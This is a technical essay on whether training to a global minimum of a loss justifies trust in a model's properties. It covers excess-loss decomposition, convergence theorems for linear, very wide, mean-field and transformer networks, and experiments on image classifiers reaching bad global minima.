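# Global minima, gradient descent and hypothesis classes as grounds for trusting a trained model

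## Loss, hypothesis class and gradient descent: what a guarantee from training needs

A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from training, in which a program adjusts the numbers inside a model, often billions of them, until the model scores well on some measure. One argument for trusting the result is that a model with the best possible score would have a desirable property, such as giving accurate probabilities, so a well-trained model has it too, at least approximately. Versions of this argument appear in proposals to train language models on human preferences, to have AI systems debate in front of a judge, and to build AI that only predicts. The argument is appealing because nobody can test a large model on every input it may meet. Related arguments rely instead on the limits of the model itself, claiming that there are functions it cannot compute, or properties it cannot lose,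 whatever numbers training settles on.

### Losses and hypothesis classes

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Its architecture is the fixed arrangement of arithmetic that uses those weights, and its hypothesis class is the set of all functions that the architecture can compute with some choice of weights. The loss, or training objective, is the number that training is meant to reduce. For one example, it measures how badly the model's output fits the right answer. The population loss is the average over the whole distribution that the data come from. Nobody has the whole distribution, so training uses the empirical loss, which is the average over the finite set of examples at hand.

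Suppose a model must forecast an event that happens 90 percent of the time in context A and 30 percent of the time in context B, and that the two contexts are equally common. A standard loss for forecasts is log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, in units called nats. A forecast of 0.9 costs 0.105 nats if the event happens and 2.303 if it does not. When the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the expected loss is

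−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

and setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives q = p. Log loss is therefore lowest at the true probabilities. A model that answers 0.9 in A and 0.3 in B has a population loss of about 0.47 nats, the average of 0.325 and 0.611, and no other function of the context does as well. What remains is the uncertainty of the event itself.

Now take a hypothesis class that must give the same forecast in both contexts, perhaps because the model never receives the context as an input. The event happens in 60 percent of all cases, so by the same calculation the best single forecast is 0.6, with a loss of about 0.67 nats. Even this forecast is 0.3 too low in A and 0.3 too high in B. The theorem that the true probabilities minimize expected log loss still holds, but it is about the minimum over all functions, and this class does not contain the function that reaches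 that minimum.

A target function is realizable if it lies in the hypothesis class; otherwise, the learning problem is misspecified. Zhao's monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), treats realizability as "a clean mathematical starting point" and regards misspecified problems, with some member of the class close enough to be useful, as more common. Whether a class is adequate also depends on whether the model is needed to predict labels or their probabilities. *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (Buna, Liu and Rebeschini, 2026) studies a two-label problem in which a random process flips some of the labels. No standard linear logistic model can match the true probabilities in this problem, but the one with the lowest population log loss still separates the two labels along exactly the right boundary.

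### Minima and gradient descent

The loss is like the height of the ground on a map where each point is a setting of the weights. A global minimum is a setting with the lowest loss of all, and there may be many. A local minimum is a setting whose loss is no higher than that of any nearby setting, though a distant one may have a lower loss. At a saddle point, the gradient (the list of slopes, one for each weight) is zero, but the loss still falls in some direction.

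A model with two weights, a and b, computes a·b·x and is trained to learn the function x. With squared error, the loss is proportional to (1 − ab)², so the global minima are all the points on the curve ab = 1. At a = b = 0 both slopes are zero, but raising both weights slightly lowers the loss, and raising one while lowering the other increases it, so that point is a saddle.

Gradient descent starts from some initial weights w and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which the loss falls fastest:

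w(t + 1) = w(t) − η∇L(w(t)),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and η sets the size of the step. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, does the same with a gradient computed from a random example or batch, which makes each step much cheaper and noisier. In the two-weight model a run that begins exactly at the saddle never moves. A run that begins nearby with two small positive weights reaches the curve of minima.

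If the loss is convex, shaped like a single bowl, any point with zero gradient is a global minimum. The one-answer forecaster has a convex loss when its forecast is written as a logistic function of one weight, and gradient descent takes the forecast to 0.6. A neural network's loss is generally not convex in its weights. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that, for such a loss, reaching a point with zero gradient does not by itself bound how far the loss is above its global minimum. Such a bound needs assumptions about the architecture, starting weights, loss and data. Reachability is the question of whether gradient descent gets close to a global minimum from its actual starting point in feasible time.

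### The argument, premise by premise

Zhao lists three things that must happen together for a trained network to be useful. The class must contain or closely approximate a good predictor, the training algorithm must find weights with a competitive empirical loss, and the function it selects must keep performing well on unseen data. Together they give low loss on new cases. An argument for trusting a model has to go further, from low loss to some property that people care about, and to the inputs that the model will meet in use. Written out, it has five premises:

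1. The property holds at every global minimum of the loss.
2. Training gets close enough to a global minimum.
3. The intended function is in the hypothesis class.
4. A model that is close to the minimum in loss is also close to having the property.
5. The inputs in deployment resemble the inputs in training.

If all five hold, the deployed model has the property, or nearly has it.

Every global minimum must have the property, because if only some do, the loss does not favor them over the others. Proofs usually establish the property for the best function among all functions, as with log loss above. The intended function must then be in the class for the result to carry over to minima that the model can reach. The one-answer forecaster's class lacks the intended function, so its probabilities are wrong even when training succeeds completely. Whether an optimal model would also be safe depends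 on the property chosen.

### Three sources of excess loss

How far a trained model falls short of the best possible loss has a standard breakdown. Learning theory long split the shortfall in two. In 2007 Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, added a term for imperfect minimization. Write L for the population loss, f* for the best of all functions, g for the best function in the hypothesis class, h for the function in the class with the lowest empirical loss, and m for the model that training actually delivers. Then

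L(m) − L(f*) = [L(g) − L(f*)] + [L(h) − L(g)] + [L(m) − L(h)].

The bracket with g and f* is the approximation error, which comes from the limited class. The bracket with h and g is the estimation error, which comes from finite data. The remaining difference, between m and h, is the optimization error. For the one-answer forecaster, the approximation error is about 0.2 nats, and neither more data nor more computing will reduce it.

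A larger class lowers the approximation error and tends to raise the estimation error. Rosenberg's lecture slides *Excess Risk Decomposition* (2018) give numbers for an artificial problem where the best achievable error rate is 0.1. Points fall uniformly on a square and take one of two colours, and each colour makes up 90 percent of the points on one side of the diagonal. Rosenberg trained decision trees on 1,024 examples. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a point's coordinates, and the depth of the tree sets the size of the class.

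| Greatest depth of tree | Approximation error | Estimation plus optimization error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.026 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.019 |
| 6 | 0.006 | 0.042 |
| 8 | 0.002 | 0.061 |

At depth 8 the class contains an almost perfect classifier, but the trained tree does worse than the one of depth 4. With 8,192 examples, the depth-8 figure in the last column drops to 0.019. Rosenberg gives estimation and optimization error as one number. Separating them would require the exact empirical minimizer, which, according to the slides, nobody knows how to find for neural networks.

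Falling short of the minimum can also be sensible. Bottou and Bousquet analysed convex problems with limited computing time. They found that stochastic methods were the worst at minimizing the empirical loss but performed best on new data, because they process more examples in that time.

### The Objective Satisfaction Assumption

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use the term Objective Satisfaction Assumption for the belief that training yields a model that actually optimizes its objective. Under this assumption, the trained model is a global minimum of the population loss over all functions. They argue that the assumption almost surely fails because each of the three errors is nonzero in practice. Real networks are finite, and the theorems showing that networks can approximate nearly any function guarantee arbitrary precision only as network size grows without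 limit. Real datasets are also finite, and often biased. Limited computing leaves the minimization unfinished, often on purpose, as when developers stop training early.

Maier and colleagues measure all three terms of the split on the population loss and state that each is nonnegative. This is true by definition for approximation and estimation error, because f* is the best of all functions and g is the best in the class. Optimization error, however, can be negative, because h is the best on the training data and another member of the class can easily have a lower population loss. Rosenberg makes this point and adds that the gap cannot be negative on the training data.

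In the forecasting example, suppose the model now has a separate weight for each context, and the training set holds ten cases from context A, in all of which the event occurred. With a true probability of 0.9, the chance of this is about 35 percent. The empirical loss for A falls toward zero as the forecast rises toward 1, so gradient descent pushes the forecast up from 0.5 and past 0.9. At 0.9 the forecast is exactly right, and the population loss in context A is 0.325 nats. But the empirical loss is still 0.105 nats above its limit, so gradient descent continues. The population loss rises to 0.470 nats at 0.99 and 0.92 nats at 0.9999. It grows without bound as the forecast approaches 1, so stopping near 0.9 can beat further training by an arbitrarily large margin.

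*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves that the same thing happens more generally for a linear model with noisy labels, more effective parameters than training examples, and true probabilities that lie in the class. With a well-chosen stopping time, the excess log loss goes to zero as the sample grows. If gradient descent keeps running, the population loss goes to infinity and the error in the model's probabilities stays above a fixed positive amount. In the paper's simulation, with 2,000 dimensions and 1,000 examples, the excess classification error also grows once the model starts to fit every training label.

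Buna and colleagues found the same pattern with flipped labels. In one of their settings, the excess error of the early-stopped model shrinks like n^(−2/3), where n is the number of examples, so halving it takes a little under three times the data. They also prove that the excess error of any linear model that fits every training label can shrink no faster than 1/log n when the number of dimensions grows like n log n. At that rate, halving the error requires squaring the number of examples, for example from a thousand to a million.

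Both results concern linear models on Gaussian data, and their stopping rules depend on the true parameters, which practitioners don't know. They prove that a good stopping time exists, which is enough to settle the question of the sign, but they leave open how to find it.

The slip does only limited damage to the case against the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. Estimation and optimization error sum to L(m) − L(g), which cannot be negative, so the total excess loss is still a sum of two nonnegative parts. But the claim that the assumption holds if and only if all three errors are zero is false, because a negative optimization error can cancel a positive estimation error, as it does for context A when training stops at exactly 0.9. Perfect cancellation in a large model would be very unlikely, so the conclusion that real models miss the exact optimum still looks safe. The assumption is also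 stronger than the five-premise argument requires, since that argument needs only a model close to the optimum, and a model whose loss is a millionth of a nat above the optimum already violates the assumption.

Jiao and colleagues measure the optimization error on the training data, which keeps it nonnegative. The three terms then no longer add up to the excess loss but only bound it from above, with a statistical term that allows for the largest gap between empirical and population loss anywhere in the class. Under either convention, a claim that a model is "close to a global minimum" must specify which loss is meant. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) describes more accurate minimization of the empirical loss as done "in the hope" of reducing the optimization error on the population. If the proof about global minima concerns the population loss, further minimizing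 the empirical loss can take the model further from what the proof describes.

### From a low loss to the property

Each pairing of a loss with a property needs its own theorem. For log loss, Wu and colleagues show that if the hypothesis class contains the true probabilities, the mean squared difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones is at most half the excess loss. The excess classification error is at most twice the square root of that mean squared difference. An excess loss of 0.01 nats thus guarantees probabilities within about 0.07 of the truth, in the root-mean-square sense, and at most 14 percentage points of extra misclassification. Because of the square root, cutting these error bounds tenfold takes a hundredfold cut in excess loss. For classification error, Buna and colleagues prove a bound proportional to the excess loss itself, but only for linear classifiers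 under their particular model of the data.

Such a theorem can also depend on the class containing the intended function. Wu and colleagues warn that their bound may fail in misspecified problems, and the one-answer forecaster is a simple example. Its loss is the lowest in its class, so its excess loss relative to that class is zero, but its probabilities are off by 0.3 everywhere.

A low average loss can also hide rare failures. Suppose one case in a million comes from a third context in which the true probability is 0.1 and the model answers 0.9. The mistake raises the expected loss in that context by about 1.8 nats, but it adds less than two millionths of a nat to the population loss. This is negligible if the desired property is good average calibration, but a population loss very close to the minimum does not establish that the model never makes a confident error of a certain kind. Zhao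 observes more generally that a function can fit well on average and still behave poorly in regions of negligible probability.

If the third context becomes so rare that the distribution never contains it, the model's answers there do not affect the loss, so a low loss carries no information about them. Two forecasters that agree on A and B but give opposite answers in the third context are both global minima, and neither more data from A and B nor better optimization can distinguish them. Maier and colleagues cite an image classifier that learned to recognize insects from photographs taken in nature. It can fail when an insect appears against an unusual background because it learned to associate foliage with insects.

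They count these failures as estimation error because they define the population as whatever the system encounters after deployment and treat the training set as an imperfect approximation to it. Bottou and Bousquet assume that training examples are independent draws from the same distribution used to measure the loss, and under that assumption more data reduces estimation error. Their split into approximation, estimation and optimization error therefore does not cover a change in inputs between training and deployment. A model could have zero error of all three kinds and still give any answer in a context that training never included.

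## Linear and very wide networks: where gradient descent reaches a global minimum

For neural networks in general, nothing guarantees the second premise, that training gets close enough to a global minimum. Blum and Rivest showed in 1992 that training even a very simple network is NP-hard (cited in Kawaguchi, 2016, *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*), and most computer scientists believe that no efficient method solves such a problem on every dataset. In practice, SGD often brings the training loss of large networks close to zero. Theorists have therefore looked for special cases in which they can prove that it will, with most success for linear networks and extremely wide ones.

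### The two-weight network

Take the two-weight model again, with its weights now called u and v and the loss ½(1 − uv)², which is zero on the curve uv = 1 and ½ at the saddle at the origin. If the steps of gradient descent are infinitely small, the weights follow a smooth path called gradient flow:

du/dt = v(1 − uv),  dv/dt = u(1 − uv).

Multiplying the first equation by u and the second by v makes their right-hand sides equal, so u² and v² change at the same rate and u² − v² stays constant. For a run that starts at (2, 0), this constant is 4. The run ends at about (2.06, 0.49), the only point with positive weights where uv = 1 and u² − v² = 4.

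From (1, −1), the constant is 0, so the weights stay equal and opposite as they shrink toward the saddle, and the loss falls from 2 to ½ and stops there. A start at (1, −0.99) escapes the saddle and ends at about (1.005, 0.995), but it first passes through about (0.14, 0), where the loss is still ½. Only starts on the line u = −v end at the saddle, and a random start misses that line with probability one.

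The gap 1 − uv shrinks at the rate u² + v², which is never less than |u² − v²|, so from (2, 0) the loss is at most ½e^(−8t). *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* (Zhang and Peyré, 2026) proves a bound of this kind for linear networks with one hidden layer and any number of inputs and outputs. It assumes that the squared norm of the loss's gradient with respect to the network's overall input-output matrix is at least 2κ times the excess loss. The excess loss at time t is then at most its initial value times e^(−2κgt), where g is a quantity computed from the starting weights that gradient flow conserves. In the two-weight network, κ is 1 and g is |u² − v²|.

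A run with g = 0 may still succeed, as the run from (0.5, 0.5) does, but the theorem no longer applies. Zhang and Peyré give an example with two inputs and two outputs in which all the starting weights involve the first input and the first output, while the target connects only the second input and the second output. The gradient is zero, so gradient descent never changes the weights.

Extra width can let gradient descent reach a global minimum despite a bad start. Suppose the network has a second pair of weights, starting at (1, 1), and predicts the average of the two products. With the first pair still at (1, −1), g is 2, and under Zhang and Peyré's scaling of time the loss stays below ½e^(−4t). For random starting weights, their result requires a width roughly proportional to the rank of the weights' covariance matrix, which can be as small as the number of inputs or outputs.

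Real training takes finite steps, which must be small enough. Gradient descent is stable near a minimum of the two-weight loss only if the step size is below 2/(u² + v²). This limit is 1 at the minimum (1, 1) but about 0.45 at (2.06, 0.49). Zhang and Peyré's theorem for finite steps also has an explicit step-size limit, which depends on the initial loss, the smoothness of the loss and the conserved quantities.

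### Linear networks of any depth

A deep linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another. It can compute only linear functions, however many layers it has, but its loss is not convex in the weights. Baldi and Hornik proved in 1989 that, for squared error and one hidden layer, every local minimum is global. Their conditions, as Kawaguchi restates them, include having the same number of inputs and outputs and a hidden layer narrower than either. Baldi and Hornik also conjectured that every local minimum is global in deeper linear networks.

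Kawaguchi proved the conjecture for any depth and any widths, under mild conditions on the data, and showed that every point with zero gradient that isn't a global minimum is a saddle. With one hidden layer, the loss curves downward in some direction at every saddle, but networks with more hidden layers also have saddles with no such direction.

The difference affects training time. With three weights and the loss ½(1 − uvw)², the origin has no curvature in any direction. If all weights start at 0.01, gradient flow takes about 4 units of time to bring them to 0.5 in the two-weight network and about 98 in the three-weight network. Starting ten times closer to the origin adds 2.3 units for two weights but multiplies the time by ten for three. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (Petit, Poon and Peyré, 2026) cites a proof that gradient descent can take time exponential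 in the depth, even for a linear network with one weight per layer and standard random initialization. All local minima of such a network are global, but gradient descent may take too long to reach one.

*Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) extends the landscape theorem to every convex, differentiable loss, provided that every hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output layers. If the loss is convex but not differentiable, bad local minima can appear.

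In *Two-Layer Linear Auto-Regressive Models Estimate Latent States*, Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2026) study a two-layer linear network that predicts the next outputs of a linear system, such as an underwater vehicle with noisy sensors, from its recent inputs and outputs. With high probability, every local minimum of the training loss is global and every saddle has a downward-curving direction. At the global minimum, the hidden layer approximates the Kalman filter, the best linear estimate of the system's hidden state, up to a linear change of coordinates. The approximation error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the length of the training record.

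General theorems show that gradient descent with small random perturbations reaches a global minimum on a landscape like this, but only if the weights are unconstrained. Sattar and colleagues prove the property of the minimum, but because they limit the size of the weights, they leave open whether training reaches it. Their evidence that it does comes from simulations of three systems. They trained with the optimizer Adam, and the hidden layer accounted for 98 to nearly 100 percent of the variance in the filter's estimates, averaged over the components of the state.

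### Very wide networks and the neural tangent kernel

A nonlinear network's output is almost linear in its weights over a small enough region, and squared error is convex in the weights of a linear model. In a very wide network, so many neurons contribute to each output that no neuron's weights have to change much to correct an error, so training can finish before the weights leave such a region. Theorists call this lazy training.

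Jacot and colleagues introduced the main tool for studying it, the neural tangent kernel, in 2018. A year later, Du and colleagues and Allen-Zhu and colleagues used it to prove convergence for networks of finite width. For m training examples, let r be the list of m errors, each the output minus the label. The kernel K is an m × m matrix whose entry for two examples is the inner product of the gradients of the network's outputs on them. It measures how far a weight change that raises one output also raises the other. With squared error, gradient flow gives

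dr/dt = −K r.

If K were constant and its smallest eigenvalue were a positive number λ, the sum of squared errors would shrink at least as fast as e^(−2λt), and training would reach a loss of zero.

K does change during training, so the proof has to limit the change. Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, spells out the steps for a network with one hidden layer of p neurons:

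1. At a random start, K is close to its expected value, whose smallest eigenvalue λ₀ is positive if no two inputs are parallel, under common choices of starting weights.
2. If the errors shrink exponentially, no neuron moves further than a distance proportional to 1/√p.
3. If no neuron moves further than that and p is large enough, K keeps most of its smallest eigenvalue, so the errors shrink exponentially.

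Steps 2 and 3 each assume the other's conclusion. To avoid circular reasoning, the proof considers the first moment either bound could fail and shows that no such moment exists.

Zhu checked the whole argument with the proof assistant Lean. The theorem applies to networks with smooth, bounded neurons (such as tanh), fixed biases and an initial output of zero. It guarantees that, with high probability, the sum of squared errors at time t is at most e^(−λ₀t/2) times its initial value. The only assumption about the data is that λ₀ is positive.

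Zhu also calculated that the theorem requires about 2.5 to 5.4 × 10¹⁵ neurons for 16 training examples with 8 input numbers each, and about 1.0 to 5.5 × 10¹⁶ for 32 examples with 16 numbers each. The required width grows as m⁴/λ₀⁴, so with the constants in Zhu's theorem, a thousand examples would require roughly 7 × 10²² neurons even if λ₀ stayed at 0.05. Zhu found a way to tighten step 1 by a factor of 36 to 121, but almost all of the width comes from the limit on how much K may change.

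These widths are sufficient, but much narrower networks may converge too. The bounds on speed are also loose. *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) cites a convergence theorem that needs a width of only order 1/λ², where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel, and allows a constant step size. But the theorem's bound on the loss barely falls during training, while the measured loss falls fast. Zhu's more basic reservation is that practical networks learn new internal features during training, which lazy training does not describe.

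### Mean-field networks

In mean-field theory, neurons can move substantially during training. The network's output is the average over m neurons, and as m goes to infinity, the network can be described by a distribution over neuron weights. The output is linear in this distribution, so a loss that is convex in the output is also convex in the distribution. In 2018 Chizat and Bach proved for several kinds of two-layer network that gradient flow reaches a global minimum if it converges and the initial distribution covers the weight space densely enough.

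Suppose, for contradiction, that the flow settled on a distribution that is not a global minimum. By convexity, adding a small amount of some kind of neuron would lower the loss. Petit and colleagues construct an "escape region" of such neurons, in which the size of each neuron's output weight keeps growing. The initial distribution covers the whole space, so some neurons are always in the region, and the average squared weight grows without limit. This contradicts the assumption that the flow had settled. In the two-weight model, the same thing happens when many pairs of weights start near the saddle, because every pair off the line u = −v grows.

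Earlier results mostly covered ReLU-like neurons and, for single-output networks, bounded neurons. Petit and colleagues extend them to networks with several outputs, to smooth activations common in language models (GELU and SiLU), and to a single attention layer with infinitely many heads. They also repair one of Chizat and Bach's proofs by adding an assumption.

Their theorem still assumes that the flow converges and that the loss meets some technical conditions near the supposed limit. For finite networks, it implies that some width is enough to come within any chosen distance of the lowest loss, but it doesn't specify that width. Unlike the neural tangent kernel, mean-field theory describes networks that learn features, but it lacks the explicit width and convergence rate that the kernel analysis provides.

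### Convergence results for transformers

*Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026) shows that gradient flow converges exponentially fast in an idealized transformer as long as the tangent kernels of its attention layers stay well-conditioned throughout training. Nobody can check this condition from the starting weights alone.

*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) analyzes gradient descent without assuming infinite width or lazy training. The main theorem covers many architectures, including multi-layer transformers with squared error. It shows that from almost every starting point, gradient descent with a suitable step size reaches a region where the gradient is small. The only width requirement is that a feedforward layer near the output has more than N·d neurons, where N is the number of training examples and d is the output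 dimension. Wang also proves that, outside a set of weights with zero volume, every point with zero gradient is a global minimum.

The two theorems together do not prove that gradient descent reaches a global minimum, because gradient descent can stay outside the exceptional set at every step and still converge to a point inside it. Wang warns against combining them into such a proof and calls the second theorem "a landscape statement rather than a direct optimization guarantee". In the two-weight model, for example, the origin is the only point with zero gradient that is not a global minimum, and the flow from (1, −1) converges to the origin without ever reaching it.

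Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *SGD Converges to Global Minimum in Deep Learning via Star-Convex Path*, tried to close this gap by observing training runs. They trained three small image networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until the loss was almost zero, then examined the paths the weights had taken. Over each pass through the data, the steps satisfied a condition called star-convexity, which roughly means that they pointed toward the final weights, though on CIFAR-10 this began only after several passes. They then proved that SGD converges to a global minimum if a stricter version of the condition holds at every step. But checking the condition requires the final weights of a successful run, so it can be used to explain why that run worked, not to predict whether a new one will.

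### Bad local minima in ReLU networks

The positive results do not extend to every nonlinear network, and a small change to the neurons can determine whether they hold. A ReLU neuron outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs. When z is negative, the neuron's output and gradient are both zero. A leaky ReLU outputs αz for negative z, with α between 0 and 1, so its gradient is never zero.

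In *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data*, Brutzkus, Globerson and colleagues (2017) study networks with one hidden layer, training only the first layer on two classes that a linear function can separate. With leaky ReLU, every point with zero gradient is a global minimum, and SGD reaches one after a number of updates that does not depend on the width. In a test on handwritten 3s and 5s, SGD reached a global minimum with 10, 100 and 1,000 hidden neurons.

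Brutzkus and colleagues prove that, with ordinary ReLU, the loss on every such dataset has a local minimum above ½, although its global minimum is zero. They construct one by choosing weights that switch off every neuron on at least half of the examples and fit the rest, so the misclassified examples produce no gradient. Kawaguchi extended the linear-network theorem to ReLU networks, but only by assuming that which neurons are active is random and independent of the input.

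Brutzkus and colleagues also show that SGD can end up in a bad minimum from an ordinary random start. They take d examples with the same label, each with a 1 in its own input position and zeros elsewhere. The network has k neurons that push the output up and k that push it down. If all k upward neurons are initially off for some example, no gradient ever turns them on for it, because the other examples use different inputs. Each neuron is initially off for a given example with probability ½, so all k upward neurons are off for that example with probability 2^(−k).

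By their theorem, SGD with 1,000 examples fails with at least 99 percent probability when k is 7 or less and succeeds with at least 99 percent probability when k is 18 or more. A single upward neuron with large enough weights could fit all 1,000 examples, so the hypothesis class contains the intended function in both cases, and the extra neurons let SGD reach it. More data would not always help because, as Petit and colleagues note, the population loss of some two-layer ReLU networks also has bad local minima, even though their hypothesis class contains the target.

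### What a convergence theorem assures

These theorems are about the training set. The theorems of Zhu and Wang allow any labels, including random ones. Random labels have no pattern to learn, so a guarantee that covers them cannot imply that the network will be right about new inputs. Brutzkus and colleagues prove that their larger networks have global minima with arbitrarily bad test error, and they need a separate argument to show that SGD avoids them. At best, convergence to a global minimum of the empirical loss establishes the second premise of the argument, and the other four need their own support.

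The conditions are also far from those of large models. Wang's width condition is the mildest of those that cover transformers, but a million examples with outputs of 1,000 numbers would still require a layer of more than a billion neurons. Proofs based on lazy training usually need a step size that shrinks in proportion as the width grows, and Zhu's theorem concerns gradient flow, whose steps are infinitely small. Wang allows larger steps, on a scale set by the network's depth and its narrower dimensions, but assumes that each step uses the entire training set and that the step size is constant. Developers of large models rely on methods such as SGD, Adam, weight decay and learning-rate schedules, which Wang leaves to future work.

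For some models, a developer can tell how far the training loss is above its global minimum without the theorem. If the lowest possible loss is zero, as with squared error in a network that can fit every label, the training loss equals that gap. With a language model's log loss, a text can usually continue in several ways, so some loss is unavoidable, and nobody knows how much.

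## Image classifiers with perfect training scores and unequal test scores

An image classifier that labels every training picture correctly has the fewest possible training errors. Its log loss can also come arbitrarily close to zero. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, point out that in a ReLU network without biases, scaling up one layer's weights changes no classification but pushes the loss on correctly labelled examples toward zero. Large image classifiers routinely get this far, so they satisfy the second premise, that training gets close to a global minimum. The first premise is the problem, because many different functions share the perfect training score and some do badly on new pictures.

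### Memorizing random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave random labels to the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. A network with 1.65 million weights still reached 100 percent training accuracy, with the same training settings and only modestly longer training. Its test accuracy was 9.8 percent, about what guessing would give. Trained on the true labels, the same network scored 85.8 percent on the test images. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95 percent of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

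Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n examples with d input numbers each. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input numbers, so a network with about 123,000 weights can fit the true labels of the 50,000 training images and wrong labels for 10,000 other images. That network has a perfect training score but misclassifies the other 10,000 images. Any class this large therefore contains bad global minima, but the theorem does not show whether training ever ends at one.

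### Training from a bad start

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, found a way to make stochastic gradient descent (SGD) produce a network that fits its training data perfectly but is less accurate on test images. They first made several copies of each training image, blacked out a random subset of the pixels in each copy, and gave every copy a random label. Starting from random weights, they trained a network on these copies until it had memorized the labels or stopped improving. They then trained it from the resulting weights in the ordinary way, on the original images with their true labels. Producing the weights for this second stage requires the training images but not their true labels.

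The experiments used four architectures (VGG16, ResNet18, ResNet50 and DenseNet40) on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CINIC-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet, with five random seeds for every setup. "Plain" SGD here means SGD without three common additions: data augmentation, which trains on randomly cropped and flipped versions of the images; a weight penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss; and momentum, which makes each step continue partly in the direction of earlier ones.

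With plain SGD, ResNet18 reached 100 percent training accuracy on CIFAR-10 from both starts. Its test accuracy was 84.8 percent from a random start and 56.0 percent from the bad one. The test accuracy gap was as large as 40 points on CIFAR-100 and comparatively small for DenseNet40. The models from the bad start also had larger weights, and small deliberate changes to an image more easily caused them to misclassify it.

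| Training method (ResNet18, CIFAR-10) | Test accuracy, random start | Test accuracy, bad start |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8 | 56.0 |
| Data augmentation | 93.4 | 89.4 |
| Weight penalty | 87.4 | 83.2 |
| Momentum | 89.2 | 89.0 |
| Augmentation and penalty | 94.7 | 94.2 |
| Augmentation and momentum | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Penalty and momentum | 89.1 | 88.9 |
| All three | 95.3 | 95.3 |

Any one of the additions repairs most of the damage, and momentum alone repairs almost all of it. Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularization, the use of methods such as a weight penalty or augmentation to push training toward simpler models, matters far more than researchers had thought. Zhang and colleagues had called it "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for good test performance, because removing augmentation and the weight penalty lowered their CIFAR-10 network's test score by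 only about three points. The two findings are compatible because Zhang and colleagues started from random weights.

Liu and colleagues also measured how far the weights moved, dividing the distance by the size of the final weights. On CIFAR-10, plain SGD moved ResNet18 by 0.95 from a random start but only 0.21 from the bad start, so it stopped at a nearby set of weights that fitted the true labels. With all three additions, the ratio from the bad start was 12.4, which they interpret as an escape from its neighbourhood. The ratio is this large partly because the final weights are small. It can reach 12.4 only if the starting weights were at least 11 times as large as the final ones, so much of the movement is shrinkage.

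The experiment is several years old, and its starting point is contrived because nobody prepares an image classifier by having it memorize noise. Practitioners also nearly always use at least one of the three additions. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training on random labels can help or hurt later training on different images, and traces the benefit to an alignment between the network's weights and the main directions of variation in the data. The five plain-SGD runs from random starts in Liu and colleagues' table differed by only a fraction of a point. Their result establishes that SGD can end at a bad global minimum, but gives little evidence of how often it does so in normal use.

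### How a starting point persists

The starting weights of a linear model can determine which global minimum gradient descent reaches. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on one example, with inputs (1, 2) and label 5. Every point on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 is a global minimum. The gradient is always a multiple of (1, 2), so gradient descent can move the weights only parallel to (1, 2). It reaches (1, 2), the minimum closest to zero, if it starts at (0, 0), and (9, −2) if it starts at (10, 0). Both models fit the training example exactly, but on the new input (2, −1) the first predicts 0 and the second predicts 20.

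Theorists call such a preference the implicit bias of the training method. Zhang and colleagues show that SGD on linear models leads to a solution with small weights, which may explain why it often generalizes well. In the example, however, SGD reaches the smallest solution because the weights start at zero. Training never removes the part of the initial weights that the data do not constrain.

A weight penalty does remove it. With the penalty, each step also shrinks the weights in every direction, so both runs end close to (1, 2). The penalty changes the loss, and (9, −2) is no longer a minimum. Momentum leaves the loss unchanged, and it could not help in the linear example because earlier gradients are also multiples of (1, 2). Its success in the image networks must depend on something the linear model lacks. One candidate is step size, since momentum at the usual setting of 0.9 moves the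 weights about ten times as far under a steady gradient. Liu and colleagues mention that very large steps might also let plain SGD escape a bad start, but they used standard step sizes to isolate the effect of regularization.

### Step size and flat minima

Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* that gradient descent with step size η can settle at a global minimum only if the loss has a curvature of at most 2/η there in every direction. At a sharper minimum, a small displacement grows with every step. Unless gradient descent lands exactly on such a minimum, it can settle only at flatter ones, and larger steps lower the limit on curvature.

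In the two-weight network, the curvature at a minimum is u² + v², and with a step size of ½ only the minima where u² + v² is below 4 are stable. Chemnitz and colleagues illustrate this network with a run from (2.5, 0.41), which is almost on the curve of minima, where u² + v² is about 6.4. Gradient flow from this point would stop almost at once. In the gradient descent run, the error 1 − uv goes from −0.025 to 0.055, then to −0.12 and 0.27, changing sign and more than doubling in size at each step. The run leaves that part of the curve and ends near (−1, −1), one of the two flattest minima.

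Chemnitz and colleagues also cite experiments in which gradient descent on realistic networks ends at minima with curvature close to 2/η, which theorists call the edge of stability. Researchers have proposed several stability conditions for SGD and have not settled on one.

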